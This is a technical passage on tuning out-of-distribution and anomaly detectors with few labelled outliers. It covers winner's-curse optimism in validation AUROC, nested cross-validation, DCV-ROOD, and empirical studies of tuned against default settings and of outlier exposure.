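The table uses 100 outliers and a true AUROC of 0.90. The larger numbers of candidates come from searches described earlier: Krumpl and colleagues' 21 detectors, their 95 combinations of detectors and settings, and the 210 combinations that Liang and colleagues tried for ODIN.

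| Candidates | c_K | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 21 | 1.89 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 95 | 2.49 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 210 | 2.76 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

With ten candidates and independent errors, the winner would show an average AUROC of about 0.932 even though every candidate's true value is 0.90. This optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates, and neighbouring values of one setting usually have highly correlated errors, so a fine grid adds less optimism than its size might suggest. The number of outliers matters more. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that for equally good candidates with normal errors, optimism is inversely proportional to the square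 root of the sample size. Using four times as many outliers therefore halves it.

Zhang and Zhao's software searches for a good model for tables of data, and it had been choosing models by their test accuracy. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), they measured how shared errors among the candidate models affect the resulting bias. A formula that ignores shared errors put the upper limit of the bias at 1.30 accuracy points. The average difference between the best test result and that of the model a separate validation set would have chosen was only 0.27 points. Part of the gap exists because the two figures measure slightly different things, but Zhang and Zhao attribute most of it to the candidates sharing test data. The difference was exactly zero on two thirds of the datasets, but 3.25 points on one. Most users have only one project, and the error in that project can be large even when the average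 is small.

### An inflated result and a bad choice

If ten candidates are equally good, the winner's validation score overstates its performance, but choosing it doesn't sacrifice any performance. Real candidates differ, and the performance lost by choosing on validation scores depends on how large those differences are relative to the noise in the scores.

For two candidates, the average loss is the true gap times the probability of picking the worse one. The table assumes 100 outliers and independent errors, so the measured difference has a standard error of 2.9 points.

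| True gap in AUROC | Chance of picking the worse candidate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 point | 37% | 0.4 points |
| 2 points | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 5 points | 4% | 0.2 points |

A mistake loses more when the gap is larger, but it is also less likely, so the average loss never exceeds 0.17 times the standard error of the difference. With r = 0.9, that would be less than 0.2 points.

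More candidates leave more room for both problems. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that splits the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate into a real part and an overstatement. If h² is the share of the variation in measured results that comes from true differences, then

overstatement = (1 − h²) × (standard deviation of the measured results) × c_K

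Suppose ten candidates have true AUROCs with a standard deviation of two points, and their measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. Then h² is 0.5 and the measured AUROCs have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. On average, the candidate with the highest measured AUROC looks 4.4 points better than a typical candidate but is really 2.2 points better, so tuning helps, but only half as much as it appears to. The truly best candidate would be 3.1 points better than a typical one, or 0.9 points better than the one chosen.

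The measured improvement can be too optimistic even with one new candidate, if the user adopts it only when it beats the current setting. Suppose the new setting is truly one point worse and the measured difference has a standard error of one point. The new setting will still beat the current one by chance about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will look half a point better on average.

### Nested cross-validation

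A separate test set removes the optimism. But splitting 100 outliers into 50 for tuning and 50 for testing makes both steps noisier and raises the error of the final AUROC from 2.1 to 2.9 points. Nested cross-validation uses every outlier for both purposes, though never at the same time. With 100 outliers and five parts, or folds, it works as follows.

1. Divide the outliers into five folds of 20, and divide the ID samples into five folds as well.
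2. Set one fold aside. Choose the best candidate using only the other four.
3. Measure that candidate on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has served once as the test.
5. Average the five test results. This is the AUROC to report.
6. Choose a candidate once more using all 100 outliers, and use that one.

For a post-hoc detector with a short list of settings, step 2 only requires comparing AUROCs on the 80 outliers. If the candidates have parameters fitted to outliers, such as the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights, step 2 needs its own inner cross-validation, hence the name "nested". Without it, the comparison would favour the candidates that fit the 80 outliers most closely.

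Different candidates may win in different folds, and their scores may be on different scales, so step 5 averages the five AUROCs instead of pooling the scores. If the winner changes often, that suggests the leading candidates are nearly equal or the set is too small to separate them.

In the example of ten equally good candidates, nested cross-validation would give 0.90 on average instead of 0.932. This removes the optimism, but the result still has a standard error of about two points. *BRIDGE* points out that nested cross-validation measures the selection procedure rather than the particular model deployed. The estimate can be slightly low because each choice in step 2 uses 80 outliers, while the final choice uses 100.

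An alternative is to keep all the outliers for tuning and widen the winner's confidence interval. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) does this by building intervals that hold for all candidates at once. The extra width approaches zero when the winner is far ahead.

### DCV-ROOD

Ordinary cross-validation divides samples at random, so images of one outlier class can end up in both the tuning and test folds. A method that trains on outliers would then be tested on classes it has already seen. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping each outlier class in a single fold, while spreading each ID class across all folds in its usual proportion.

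They add further rules for classes that form a hierarchy. If all the outliers were birds and all the ID classes were mammals, the test would be too easy, so they choose outlier classes from each broader category. They also spread the finest ID categories over all folds. If a classifier for dogs and cats were trained without any Shih Tzus, a detector could flag one as an outlier even though it is a dog.

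Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested DCV-ROOD with eight detectors on 11 pairs of ID and outlier data, with and without outlier exposure. As a reference, they averaged results over 100 random splits and noted which pairs of detectors differed significantly. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times and checked whether it found the same differences. Across five performance measures and two significance levels, it detected a difference that appeared in the reference in 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs on average. Where the reference showed no difference, it reported one in 0.5 to 2.1 runs.

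One measure was the share of outliers caught at a 5% false alarm rate, which is one minus FPR95. At the 5% significance level, DCV-ROOD found 187 of a possible 190 differences. It also reported 18 that were not in the reference. Of these, 15 involved two pairs of detectors with reference p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, just above the cut-off, so some may be real differences.

The results support DCV-ROOD as a substitute for 100 random splits of the same data that needs much less computation. Because both methods used the same datasets, their agreement is not evidence about outliers from a new source. DCV-ROOD evaluates detectors but does not tune them, so a user who wants to choose settings has to add the inner loop, and should keep each outlier class together there too.

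## Experiments on how many labelled outliers are enough

Experiments that vary the number of labelled outliers, which these studies call anomalies, have reached different conclusions about how many are enough. In a study of medical images, 20 were enough to choose nearly the best settings. In a much larger comparison, many detectors did worse when tuned on a few outliers than when tuned on none. A third study, with simulated factory data, found that the best kind of detector depends largely on the number of labelled outliers. Most of the detectors in these studies learn from normal data alone.

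### Twenty anomalies for a medical autoencoder

Shvetsova, Bakker and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging with Deep Perceptual Autoencoders*, looked for tumours in lymph-node slides and for disease in chest X-rays. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then tries to rebuild it. If it has only seen normal images in training, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. The score compares the original image x with the rebuilt image x̌, using features f from a separate network trained on ImageNet:

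score(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x̌)‖₁ / ‖f(x)‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values.

The main settings are the bottleneck size, the layer that supplies the features, and image preprocessing, such as resolution. These are hard to choose well using normal images alone. For example, a larger bottleneck lowers the reconstruction error on normal images, but it may also let the network reconstruct tumours accurately.

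The lymph-node images came from the Camelyon16 collection. Shvetsova and colleagues trained on 7,612 tiles of healthy tissue and tested on 4,000 healthy tiles and 817 tumour tiles. They had 200 tumour tiles for tuning, all from 4 of the 110 available tumour slides. The X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection labelled for 14 findings. The tuning images for the two main X-ray sets showed only the most common finding, infiltration. The tuning anomalies were therefore much less varied than the test anomalies, as they would be in a hospital that has examples of only a few diseases.

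They chose the settings by three-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they trained every candidate on two thirds of the normal images and measured its AUROC on the remaining third plus a third of the tuning anomalies. They then retrained the candidate with the highest average AUROC on all the normal images.

A smaller set of clear-cut X-rays already had its own validation split, so there they trained three times on that split instead.

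To find out how many labelled anomalies are needed to tune a detector, researchers varied the number of anomalies and the number of types, counting each tumour slide or X-ray finding as one type. They drew several validation sets for each combination. With 20 anomalies of a single type, the chosen settings had a test AUROC within 2% of the best candidate's.

Each fold then held only six or seven anomalies. That is too few to estimate a detector's AUROC well, but they can still reveal bad settings, which is the benefit Shvetsova and colleagues describe. The result covers one detector, with a fairly small search over its settings, on two kinds of image.

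They also compared this way of choosing settings with picking the settings that gave the lowest reconstruction error on normal images. The table shows test AUROC for the same detector, using the full tuning sets rather than 20 anomalies.

| Images | Chosen by rebuilding error | Chosen with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes | 0.879 | 0.927 |
| X-rays, clear cases | 0.893 | 0.920 |
| X-rays, taken from behind | 0.689 | 0.703 |
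| X-rays, taken from the front | 0.564 | 0.586 |

The labels helped on all four sets, by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

### Default settings against tuned settings

A user with few labels can also keep the settings that a detector's inventors recommend. Shvetsova and colleagues compared these default settings with tuned ones for three rival detectors. Deep GEO trains a classifier to recognise how an image was rotated or shifted, and treats images it classifies badly as anomalies. PIAD reconstructs images, much like the autoencoder. Deep IF runs an isolation forest on features from a pre-trained network, looking for samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Each cell shows the AUROC with default settings, then with tuned ones.

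| Images | Deep GEO | PIAD | Deep IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes | 0.524 → 0.459 | 0.854 → 0.895 | 0.876 → 0.906 |
| X-rays, clear cases | 0.858 → 0.853 | 0.880 → 0.873 | 0.766 → 0.853 |
| X-rays, taken from behind | 0.602 → 0.636 | 0.680 → 0.687 | 0.522 → 0.472 |
| X-rays, taken from the front | 0.531 → 0.544 | 0.574 → 0.586 | 0.543 → 0.561 |

Tuning raised AUROC in eight cases and lowered it in four, for an average gain of one point. The largest drop, 6.5 points for Deep GEO on lymph nodes, may be due to chance, because the default result had a standard deviation of 11.1 points over three runs. Deep GEO was also poorly suited to these images, because tissue under a microscope has no right way up.

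Deep IF's drop of five points on X-rays taken from behind is harder to attribute to chance, because its results varied by only about half a point between runs. The tuning images showed only infiltration, which is the most common finding, so a shortage of labels is an unlikely cause. The test images showed all 14 findings, and the settings may have suited infiltration but few of the others.

The same three detectors were also tested with tuned and default settings in 60 comparisons on ordinary photographs and house numbers. In each, one class was normal, the other nine were anomalies, and the tuning anomalies came from only one of the nine. Tuned settings did better than the defaults in 41 cases, worse in 17 and equally well in two. Changes ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 9.7, and the average was a gain of 0.9. All the tuning sets had little variety but most were not small, so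 these results are better evidence about the effect of low variety than of small size.

Other work suggests that default settings can be far from the best. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in the performance of the local outlier factor (LOF), which flags samples in unusually sparse surroundings, when only the number of neighbours changed. For one type of autoencoder, the difference between settings was 37-fold. These ratios presumably refer to a measure other than AUROC, which could hardly vary that much because guessing already gives 0.5.

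Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, chose settings for new datasets by learning which settings had worked on older ones. This used no labels from the new dataset and improved on the defaults by an average of 58% for LOF and 66% for isolation forests. *Anomaly Detection with Score Distribution Discrimination* (2023) uses labelled anomalies to tune several of its baseline detectors, citing earlier evidence that tuning on even a small validation set often gives better results than default settings.

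### From half of the anomalies to none

In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) report less encouraging results for small sets. They compared 24 detectors on 40 tabular datasets and 12 detectors on six image collections, with ten detectors in both comparisons. For each detector and dataset, they sampled 100 random combinations of settings. The validation data contained a fifth of the normal samples and up to half of the anomalies, and they kept the other half for testing.

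The image tasks fall into two groups. A statistical anomaly looks unusual as a whole, like a digit with streaks across it. A semantic anomaly shows a different kind of object from the normal images but can otherwise look ordinary. For example, if the normal images are birds, most of them against the sky, an airplane in the sky is a semantic anomaly.

The table gives average test AUROC at the two ends of the experiment. VAE and WAE are autoencoders that also control how the compressed codes are distributed, and OC-SVM draws a boundary around the normal data. An fmGAN trains one network to generate fake samples and a second to tell them from real ones, and the second helps detect anomalies.

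| Detector | Statistical, half | Statistical, none | Semantic, half | Semantic, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAE | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| VAE | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| kNN | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| OC-SVM | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| fmGAN | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

On semantic images, fmGAN ranked first when half of the anomalies were available for choosing settings. It ranked last when none were, and did no better than guessing. Škvára and colleagues suggest that, with enough labelled anomalies, choosing settings becomes similar to training a classifier, with the settings acting as its parameters. A ranking of detectors based on many labelled anomalies would therefore mislead a user who has none.

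On tabular data, OC-SVM had the best average rank of the 24, at 2.9, with half of the anomalies. With no anomalies, it tied with kNN for first place at 6.0.

"Half" also means very different numbers of anomalies in different datasets: seven in a small dataset about surgical patients, 27,000 in each CIFAR-10 task, and almost 200,000 in a dataset of network attacks. For seven of the 40 tabular datasets, the validation set never contains more than 25 anomalies.

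Between these two extremes, the chosen settings got worse as the number of anomalies fell. Many detectors did worse with few anomalies than with none. OC-SVM was affected most, and VAE to some extent. Performance declined slowly for kNN, WAE and RealNVP, which estimates how probable each sample is under the normal data. Škvára and colleagues attribute this steadiness to more exact estimates of that probability.

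The range of settings searched may also matter. Their kNN search covered the number of neighbours and three ways of computing the distance. The OC-SVM search also covered different kernels, the functions that determine what shapes its boundary can take. With half of the anomalies, fixing the kernel and one other setting worsened OC-SVM's average rank from 2.9 to 8.1 and lowered its AUROC by 0.06. A few anomalies may not be enough to tell which kernel is best.

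### What the curve measures

Both the number of labels and the method of choosing settings changed along the curve, so these results may not be the effect of having fewer labels alone.

- With half of the anomalies, Škvára and colleagues chose the settings with the highest validation AUROC.
- With none, they used published defaults for the older detectors. For the deep ones, they chose the model that gave normal validation samples the lowest scores.
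- In between, they looked only at a fixed share of the validation samples, such as the 5% with the highest scores. They chose the settings with the highest precision, which is the share of those samples that are anomalies.

They used precision because the highest-scoring samples may all be anomalies or all be normal, and AUROC needs both. But precision among the top samples can favour a detector with a poor AUROC. Suppose the user inspects the top ten of 100 anomalies and 900 normal samples. Setting A puts ten anomalies at the top and scores the other 90 no better than chance, so its precision is 100% but its AUROC is only about 0.55. Setting B puts one normal sample at the very top, followed by all 100 anomalies, so its precision is 90% and its AUROC is above 0.99.

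| Setting | Precision in the top ten | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.55 |
| B | 90% | 0.999 |

The precision rule picks A, even though B is nearly perfect. Some of the decline with few anomalies may therefore come from the rule rather than from the shortage of labels. The jump at zero is even harder to interpret, because the settings there come from a different procedure. In very small datasets, the top few per cent may not contain enough samples to compare settings. Škvára and colleagues call the choice at the smallest shares "essentially arbitrary" for photographs of factory defects, where each task has just over 300 images.

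An earlier study, *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2018), gives a cleaner comparison. It tested six detectors on 35 tabular datasets, using the precision rule at both 5% and 1%. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better. Only the number of inspected samples differs between the 5% and 1% rows.

| Settings chosen by | kNN | VAE | fmGAN |
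|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with all labels | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Precision in the top 5% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Precision in the top 1% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

With fewer labels, fmGAN did worse relative to kNN. kNN had at most five settings to choose from, but fmGAN had up to 450, so a small validation set had far more chances to pick a bad setting for fmGAN.

### Faulty products in a simulated factory

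*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) used generated data, so the test set could be as large as needed. Each product had either two or ten measurements. Healthy products formed three clusters, and faulty ones were scattered around a sphere. The two groups overlapped slightly, so even an ideal detector had an AUROC of 0.99.

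Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors. Six train only on healthy products and use the faulty ones just to choose settings. The other eight also train on the faulty products. The researchers chose settings by five-fold cross-validation, retrained each detector on all the training data, and tested it on 40,960 new products.

With 20 or fewer faulty examples, the detectors that learn from healthy products did best on both problems, and the best of them was usually kNN or LOF. With 50 or more, detectors that train on faulty products did best. On the problem with ten measurements, the switch happened between 30 and 40 faulty examples. Adding more healthy products made little difference.

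kNN itself gained little from more labels. With ten measurements and five faulty examples, its test AUROC was between 0.954 and 0.975 in 95% of simulations. With 50 faulty examples and ten times as many healthy ones, the range was 0.969 to 0.974. The other detectors overtook it because they improved, not because it got worse.

The study also measures how far validation AUROC can be from test AUROC. The table gives the difference (test minus validation), in points, as a range that covers 95% of simulations. The "winner" is the detector with the highest validation AUROC among the 14.

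| Faulty examples | Winner, two measurements | Winner, ten measurements | kNN alone, ten measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −47.6 to 1.6 | −13.1 to 1.5 | −4.4 to 12.2 |
| 10 | −12.6 to 1.5 | −9.4 to 2.4 | −3.0 to 6.8 |
| 25 | −5.2 to 1.5 | −4.1 to 1.5 | −2.4 to 3.6 |
| 50 | −3.7 to 1.3 | −2.2 to 2.1 | −1.8 to 3.0 |

kNN's test result could be well above or below its validation result. The winner's was seldom much above and often far below, which shows the effect of optimism. With five faulty examples, each fold contains just one, so the AUROC for that fold is simply the share of healthy products that score below a single faulty one.

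The noise also affected which detector scored highest. On the problem with two measurements and five faulty examples, XGBOD, which feeds the scores of other detectors into a set of decision trees, had the highest validation AUROC in 28% of simulations, but it was not among the five detectors that most often scored highest on the test data. Wheat and colleagues suggest that detectors with many parameters are more likely to score highest on the validation data by overfitting.

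These conditions are favourable because the validation and test faults came from the same distribution. The drop could be larger in a factory where a new kind of fault appears later.

### Why the studies disagree

Shvetsova and colleagues compared the settings chosen using labelled outliers with the best settings in their search, while Škvára and colleagues compared theirs with settings chosen without labels. A small labelled set can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the other.

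Suppose the candidates' true AUROCs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of two points, and the validation set has 20 outliers and plenty of ID samples. Suppose also that the sampling errors of similar candidates, such as neighbouring values of one setting, have a correlation of 0.9, while those of unrelated candidates are independent. The table uses the sampling errors from the previous section to estimate how many AUROC points better the chosen candidate truly is than a typical one.

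| Candidates | Truly best candidate | Chosen from similar candidates | Chosen from unrelated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

If the default is two points better than a typical candidate, choosing among 100 candidates beats it when the candidates are similar but not when they are unrelated. Tuning on 20 outliers can therefore be better than picking a setting at random but worse than keeping a good default.

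With a longer list of candidates, the chosen candidate falls further short of the best one on the list, but it still improves on average. This calculation assumes that all candidates have equally noisy validation results. If some are noisier, they will be chosen too often, and a long list gives more chances for this to happen.

The number of outliers needed also depends on how sensitive the detector is to its settings. A wrong choice does little harm if all the settings work about equally well, and even 20 outliers will usually reveal any that are terrible. Small sets are least reliable when the search is wide and many settings look good on a few outliers but differ by several points in use. OC-SVM, with its choice of kernels, fits this description better than kNN does.

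How similar the validation anomalies are to the test anomalies does not by itself explain the disagreement. Škvára and colleagues split the anomalies at random, so the two sets were similar, but small validation sets still did badly. Shvetsova and colleagues tuned on a single type of anomaly and still came within 2% of the best result. Using validation anomalies that differ from the test anomalies can reduce performance further, as it may have done for Deep IF, and labelling more anomalies of the same type would not recover that loss.

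One precaution is to keep the default setting unless another clearly beats it. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), an audit of anomaly detectors for networks of linked data, uses a tie band of 0.002 when comparing settings by validation AUROC. With 20 outliers, the band should be much wider. For two settings with AUROCs near 0.90 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, ten times that band.

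### Evidence on post-hoc detectors

None of these experiments used post-hoc detectors such as ReAct or ODIN, which are applied to a trained classifier. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies the number of validation outliers used to tune such detectors. Recent papers instead tune on one validation set of fixed size, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* does.

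How far the results carry over probably depends on which options are being compared. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) uses OpenOOD's validation outliers to choose between only two scores for some of its classifiers, the maximum softmax probability and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. These scores are closely related, so choosing between them with a small set should reduce detection performance very little. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) lists 42 to 139 settings for the Mahalanobis detector, depending on the network, because the features can come from many different layers. For KNN, it lists 210 to 695. Scores from distant layers may share much less error than scores from neighbouring values of k, which would make it harder to choose among these settings with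 a small set.

The missing experiment would take little compute, because post-hoc detectors need no retraining. A researcher could store every candidate's scores on a large outlier set, then repeatedly draw 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 validation outliers at random. On each draw, they would choose the candidate with the highest AUROC and compare its test result with those of the default and the candidate that tests best. Using the same selection rule at every sample size would isolate the effect of the number of labels, and drawing the validation outliers from one source at a time would show how much the variety of outliers matters.

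## Choosing among methods that train on outliers

Trying another setting of a post-hoc detector takes almost no compute, but with outlier-aware training nearly every new setting requires training another network. These methods can also use labelled outliers for training as well as validation. An outlier that the network has trained on is no longer a fair validation sample, so using more outliers for training leaves fewer for validation.

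### The choices in outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds one term to the usual classification loss:

loss = average of −log f_y(x) over ID samples + λ × average of H(x′) over outliers

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of x, and λ is the weight of the new term. H measures how far the predictions for an outlier x′ are from equal probabilities for all k classes:

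H(x′) = −(1/k) · Σ_c log f_c(x′)

The term mainly penalises confident predictions. With four classes, H is 1.39 when each class gets 25%, 1.44 when the probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and 3.46 when they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.89 to 0.98 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.73 to 0.88 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Detection of some near outliers hardly improved. With CIFAR-10 images as the test outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757.

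Practitioners have to use validation to choose the weight on the outlier loss, the pool of training outliers, the rule for sampling from the pool, and when to stop training. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and made sure that the weight barely affected classification accuracy.

The variety of the outlier pool mattered more than its size. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5% (higher is better), compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images in a web collection made almost no difference. Noisy copies of ID images failed as training outliers because the classifier memorised the noise.

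Sampling hard outliers more often improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of easy ones, such as pure noise. The better sampling rule therefore depends on which outliers the validation set contains.

Most of the finished image classifiers were fine-tuned for ten epochs, or passes through the ID training data. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start did better than a fine-tuned one, with a classification error of 4.3% instead of 5.3%, but took longer to train.

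Testing every combination of three weights, two pools and two sampling rules takes 12 training runs. Comparing stopping points adds no runs, because the user can save copies of the network during each run.

### Variation between training runs

The same settings can produce different detectors, because training depends on a random seed that fixes, for example, the order of the training images. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) repeated each experiment with five seeds. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and images of textures as outliers, outlier exposure averaged an FPR95 of 27.9%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. A variant that trains the network to give outliers a high energy averaged 37.3%, with a standard error of 9.1 points.

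The standard error over five runs is the standard deviation between runs divided by √5, so the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point for outlier exposure and 20 points for the energy variant. With one run of each, the energy variant could easily have looked like the better method.

This variation is a problem if the user picks the best settings and then retrains, because the new network loses any luck the winning seed brought. A user who plans to retrain should therefore compare averages over several seeds. With five seeds, 12 candidates take 60 runs. Deploying the winning network itself avoids the problem because that network keeps its seed's luck.

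### Three ways to use 60 labelled outliers

Suppose a user has 60 labelled outliers and 12 candidates. The table compares three plans, assuming one seed per candidate and plenty of in-distribution samples.

| Plan | Labelled outliers used for training | Outliers behind each validation result | Standard error at AUROC 0.90 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for validation | 0 | 60 | 2.7 points | 12 |
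| 40 for training, 20 for validation | 40 | 20 | 4.6 points | 12 |
| Three-fold cross-validation, then retraining | 40 per fold, 60 at the end | 60 | about 2.7 points | 37 |

These errors cover only the sampling of outliers, and variation between seeds would add to them. If all 12 candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's validation score would overstate its true performance by an average of about 4.3 points with 60 validation outliers and 7.5 points with 20.

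The user can validate on all 60 labelled outliers if the training outliers can come from somewhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues used web images without labelling them one by one. For the CIFAR classifiers, they removed only the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets, so other photographs of cats and trucks could remain. A pool like this needs no labels. If it is unavailable, the user can still tune a post-hoc detector.

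The 40/20 split makes sense only if the labelled outliers contain something that a general pool lacks, such as the typical faults of one machine. Even then, the 20 validation outliers are a weak basis for choosing a method, because misclassifying one more of them raises FPR95 by five percentage points.

Cross-validation uses every outlier for both training and validation, but it takes three training runs per candidate and one more at the end. That final run trains on all 60 outliers, which leaves none to check the network, so the user has to trust that settings chosen with 40 training outliers also suit 60. The final run also has to stop after a fixed number of epochs chosen during cross-validation. As in DCV-ROOD, all outliers of the same class have to go in the same fold.

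None of the three plans leaves outliers for a final test. That takes new labels or another layer of cross-validation.

If a varied pool is available, using all 60 outliers for validation is the safest start. The other plans are worthwhile only if training on 40 outliers improves the detector a lot, as training on about that many did in Wheat and colleagues' simulated factory.

### Shrinking the validation set in DIAD

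*Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Chang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training anomalies and the size of the validation set separately. Its detector, DIAD, learns in two stages. The first stage builds decision trees without labelled training data to find sparse regions, where a large part of the possible range contains few samples. For example, if a quarter of the range of blood pressures contains 0.1% of patients, its sparsity is 0.25/0.001, or 250. The second stage adjusts the trees so that labelled anomalies score higher than normal samples.

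The DIAD experiments used 15 tabular datasets, with 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. In the training data, only 5 to 120 anomalies and a matching number of normal samples had labels. Further runs cut the validation set to 8% and 4% of all the data. The table shows DIAD's average test AUROC.

| Labelled training anomalies | 16% for validation | 8% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
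| 5 | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| 15 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| 30 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| 60 | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
| 120 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.904 |

Cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size lowered DIAD's score by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Three other methods lost 0.5 to 1.9 points, and DIAD scored higher than them throughout. Increasing the number of training anomalies from 5 to 120 added about 1.5 points, but increasing it from 30 to 60 lowered the average by up to a point, so differences this small deserve little weight.

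Even the smallest validation sets were large compared with the training labels. One dataset that Chang and colleagues describe has 7,200 thyroid patients, 500 of them anomalies, so 4% of it contains about 20 anomalies and 16% about 80. Another has 620,000 school funding proposals, 5% of them anomalies, so 4% of it contains about 1,240. A user with five labelled anomalies in total has far fewer to use for validation.

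Chang and colleagues also used more labels to choose settings than the table suggests. For the second stage, they searched four learning rates and two losses with 120 training anomalies, then reused the best combination when training with fewer anomalies. They also used labelled validation data to select the model from the first stage, which otherwise trains without labels.

How DIAD used its labels mattered more than the size of the validation set. With five training anomalies, a version that adjusted the trees' leaf values but not their structure had an AUROC of 0.848, lower than the 0.871 DIAD had without any training anomalies.

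### What a few training outliers can do

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studied what a detector can learn from a few outlier images, or from just one. *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila) later measured the effect of five and ten labelled outliers on CIFAR-10, with one class as ID and the other nine as outliers.

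A simple way to use a few outliers is to subtract one distance from another:

score(x) = distance from the ID samples − λ × distance from the known outliers

This λ is unrelated to the one in outlier exposure. An image close to the known outliers keeps a high score because little is subtracted from it. With λ = 1 and Mahalanobis distances, this is the existing detector MDiff. Its weakness is that five images give a very poor estimate of how outlier features vary. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore make λ smaller when the estimate is unstable. They measure instability by redrawing the samples many times, as in a bootstrap, and recording how much the covariance matrix changes.

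| Detector | No outliers | 5 outliers | 10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis, plain difference | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted λ | 0.860 | 0.912 | 0.919 |
| Mahalanobis with nearest neighbours, adjusted λ | 0.876 | 0.918 | 0.927 |

With five outliers, the first two detectors performed worse than with none, but AUROC rose by four to five points with the adjusted λ. One setting in the adjustment came from a search on the airplane task, which belongs to the same benchmark, so the advantage may be slightly overstated.

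Doorenbos and colleagues also tested two methods from Liznerski and colleagues on medical images. One is BCE, an ordinary classifier of ID samples against outliers, and the other is HSC. Across three collections, BCE had an average AUROC of 0.795 and HSC had 0.767, while a Mahalanobis detector that used no outliers had 0.847. The test was harsh because the methods had to learn from images that a detector, rather than a person, had labelled as outliers. BCE still beat the Mahalanobis detector on one of the three collections, the retina photographs.

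A larger labelling budget can help much more. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* cut FPR95 from 22.16% to 3.60% by raising the budget from 100 labels to 2,000. Outliers made up 10% of its pool of CIFAR-10 and texture images, so a random sample of 100 images would contain about 10 outliers, and a sample of 2,000 about 200. At the crowdworker rate of $0.72 per image, the extra 1,900 labels would cost about $1,370. Newer methods try to get the same benefit from unlabelled data.

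### Training on unlabelled deployment data

WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains a detector on the unlabelled mixture of ID samples and outliers that a classifier receives in use. The detector learns to flag as much of this mixture as possible under two limits. It may flag only about 5% of the samples known to be ID, and the classification loss may not exceed twice that of the original classifier.

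For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are outliers, and two detectors each accept 95% of the 900 ID inputs, or 855. If detector A also accepts 30 outliers and detector B accepts 60, they accept 885 and 915 inputs in total. The better detector has the lower total, and we can count that total without knowing which inputs are outliers.

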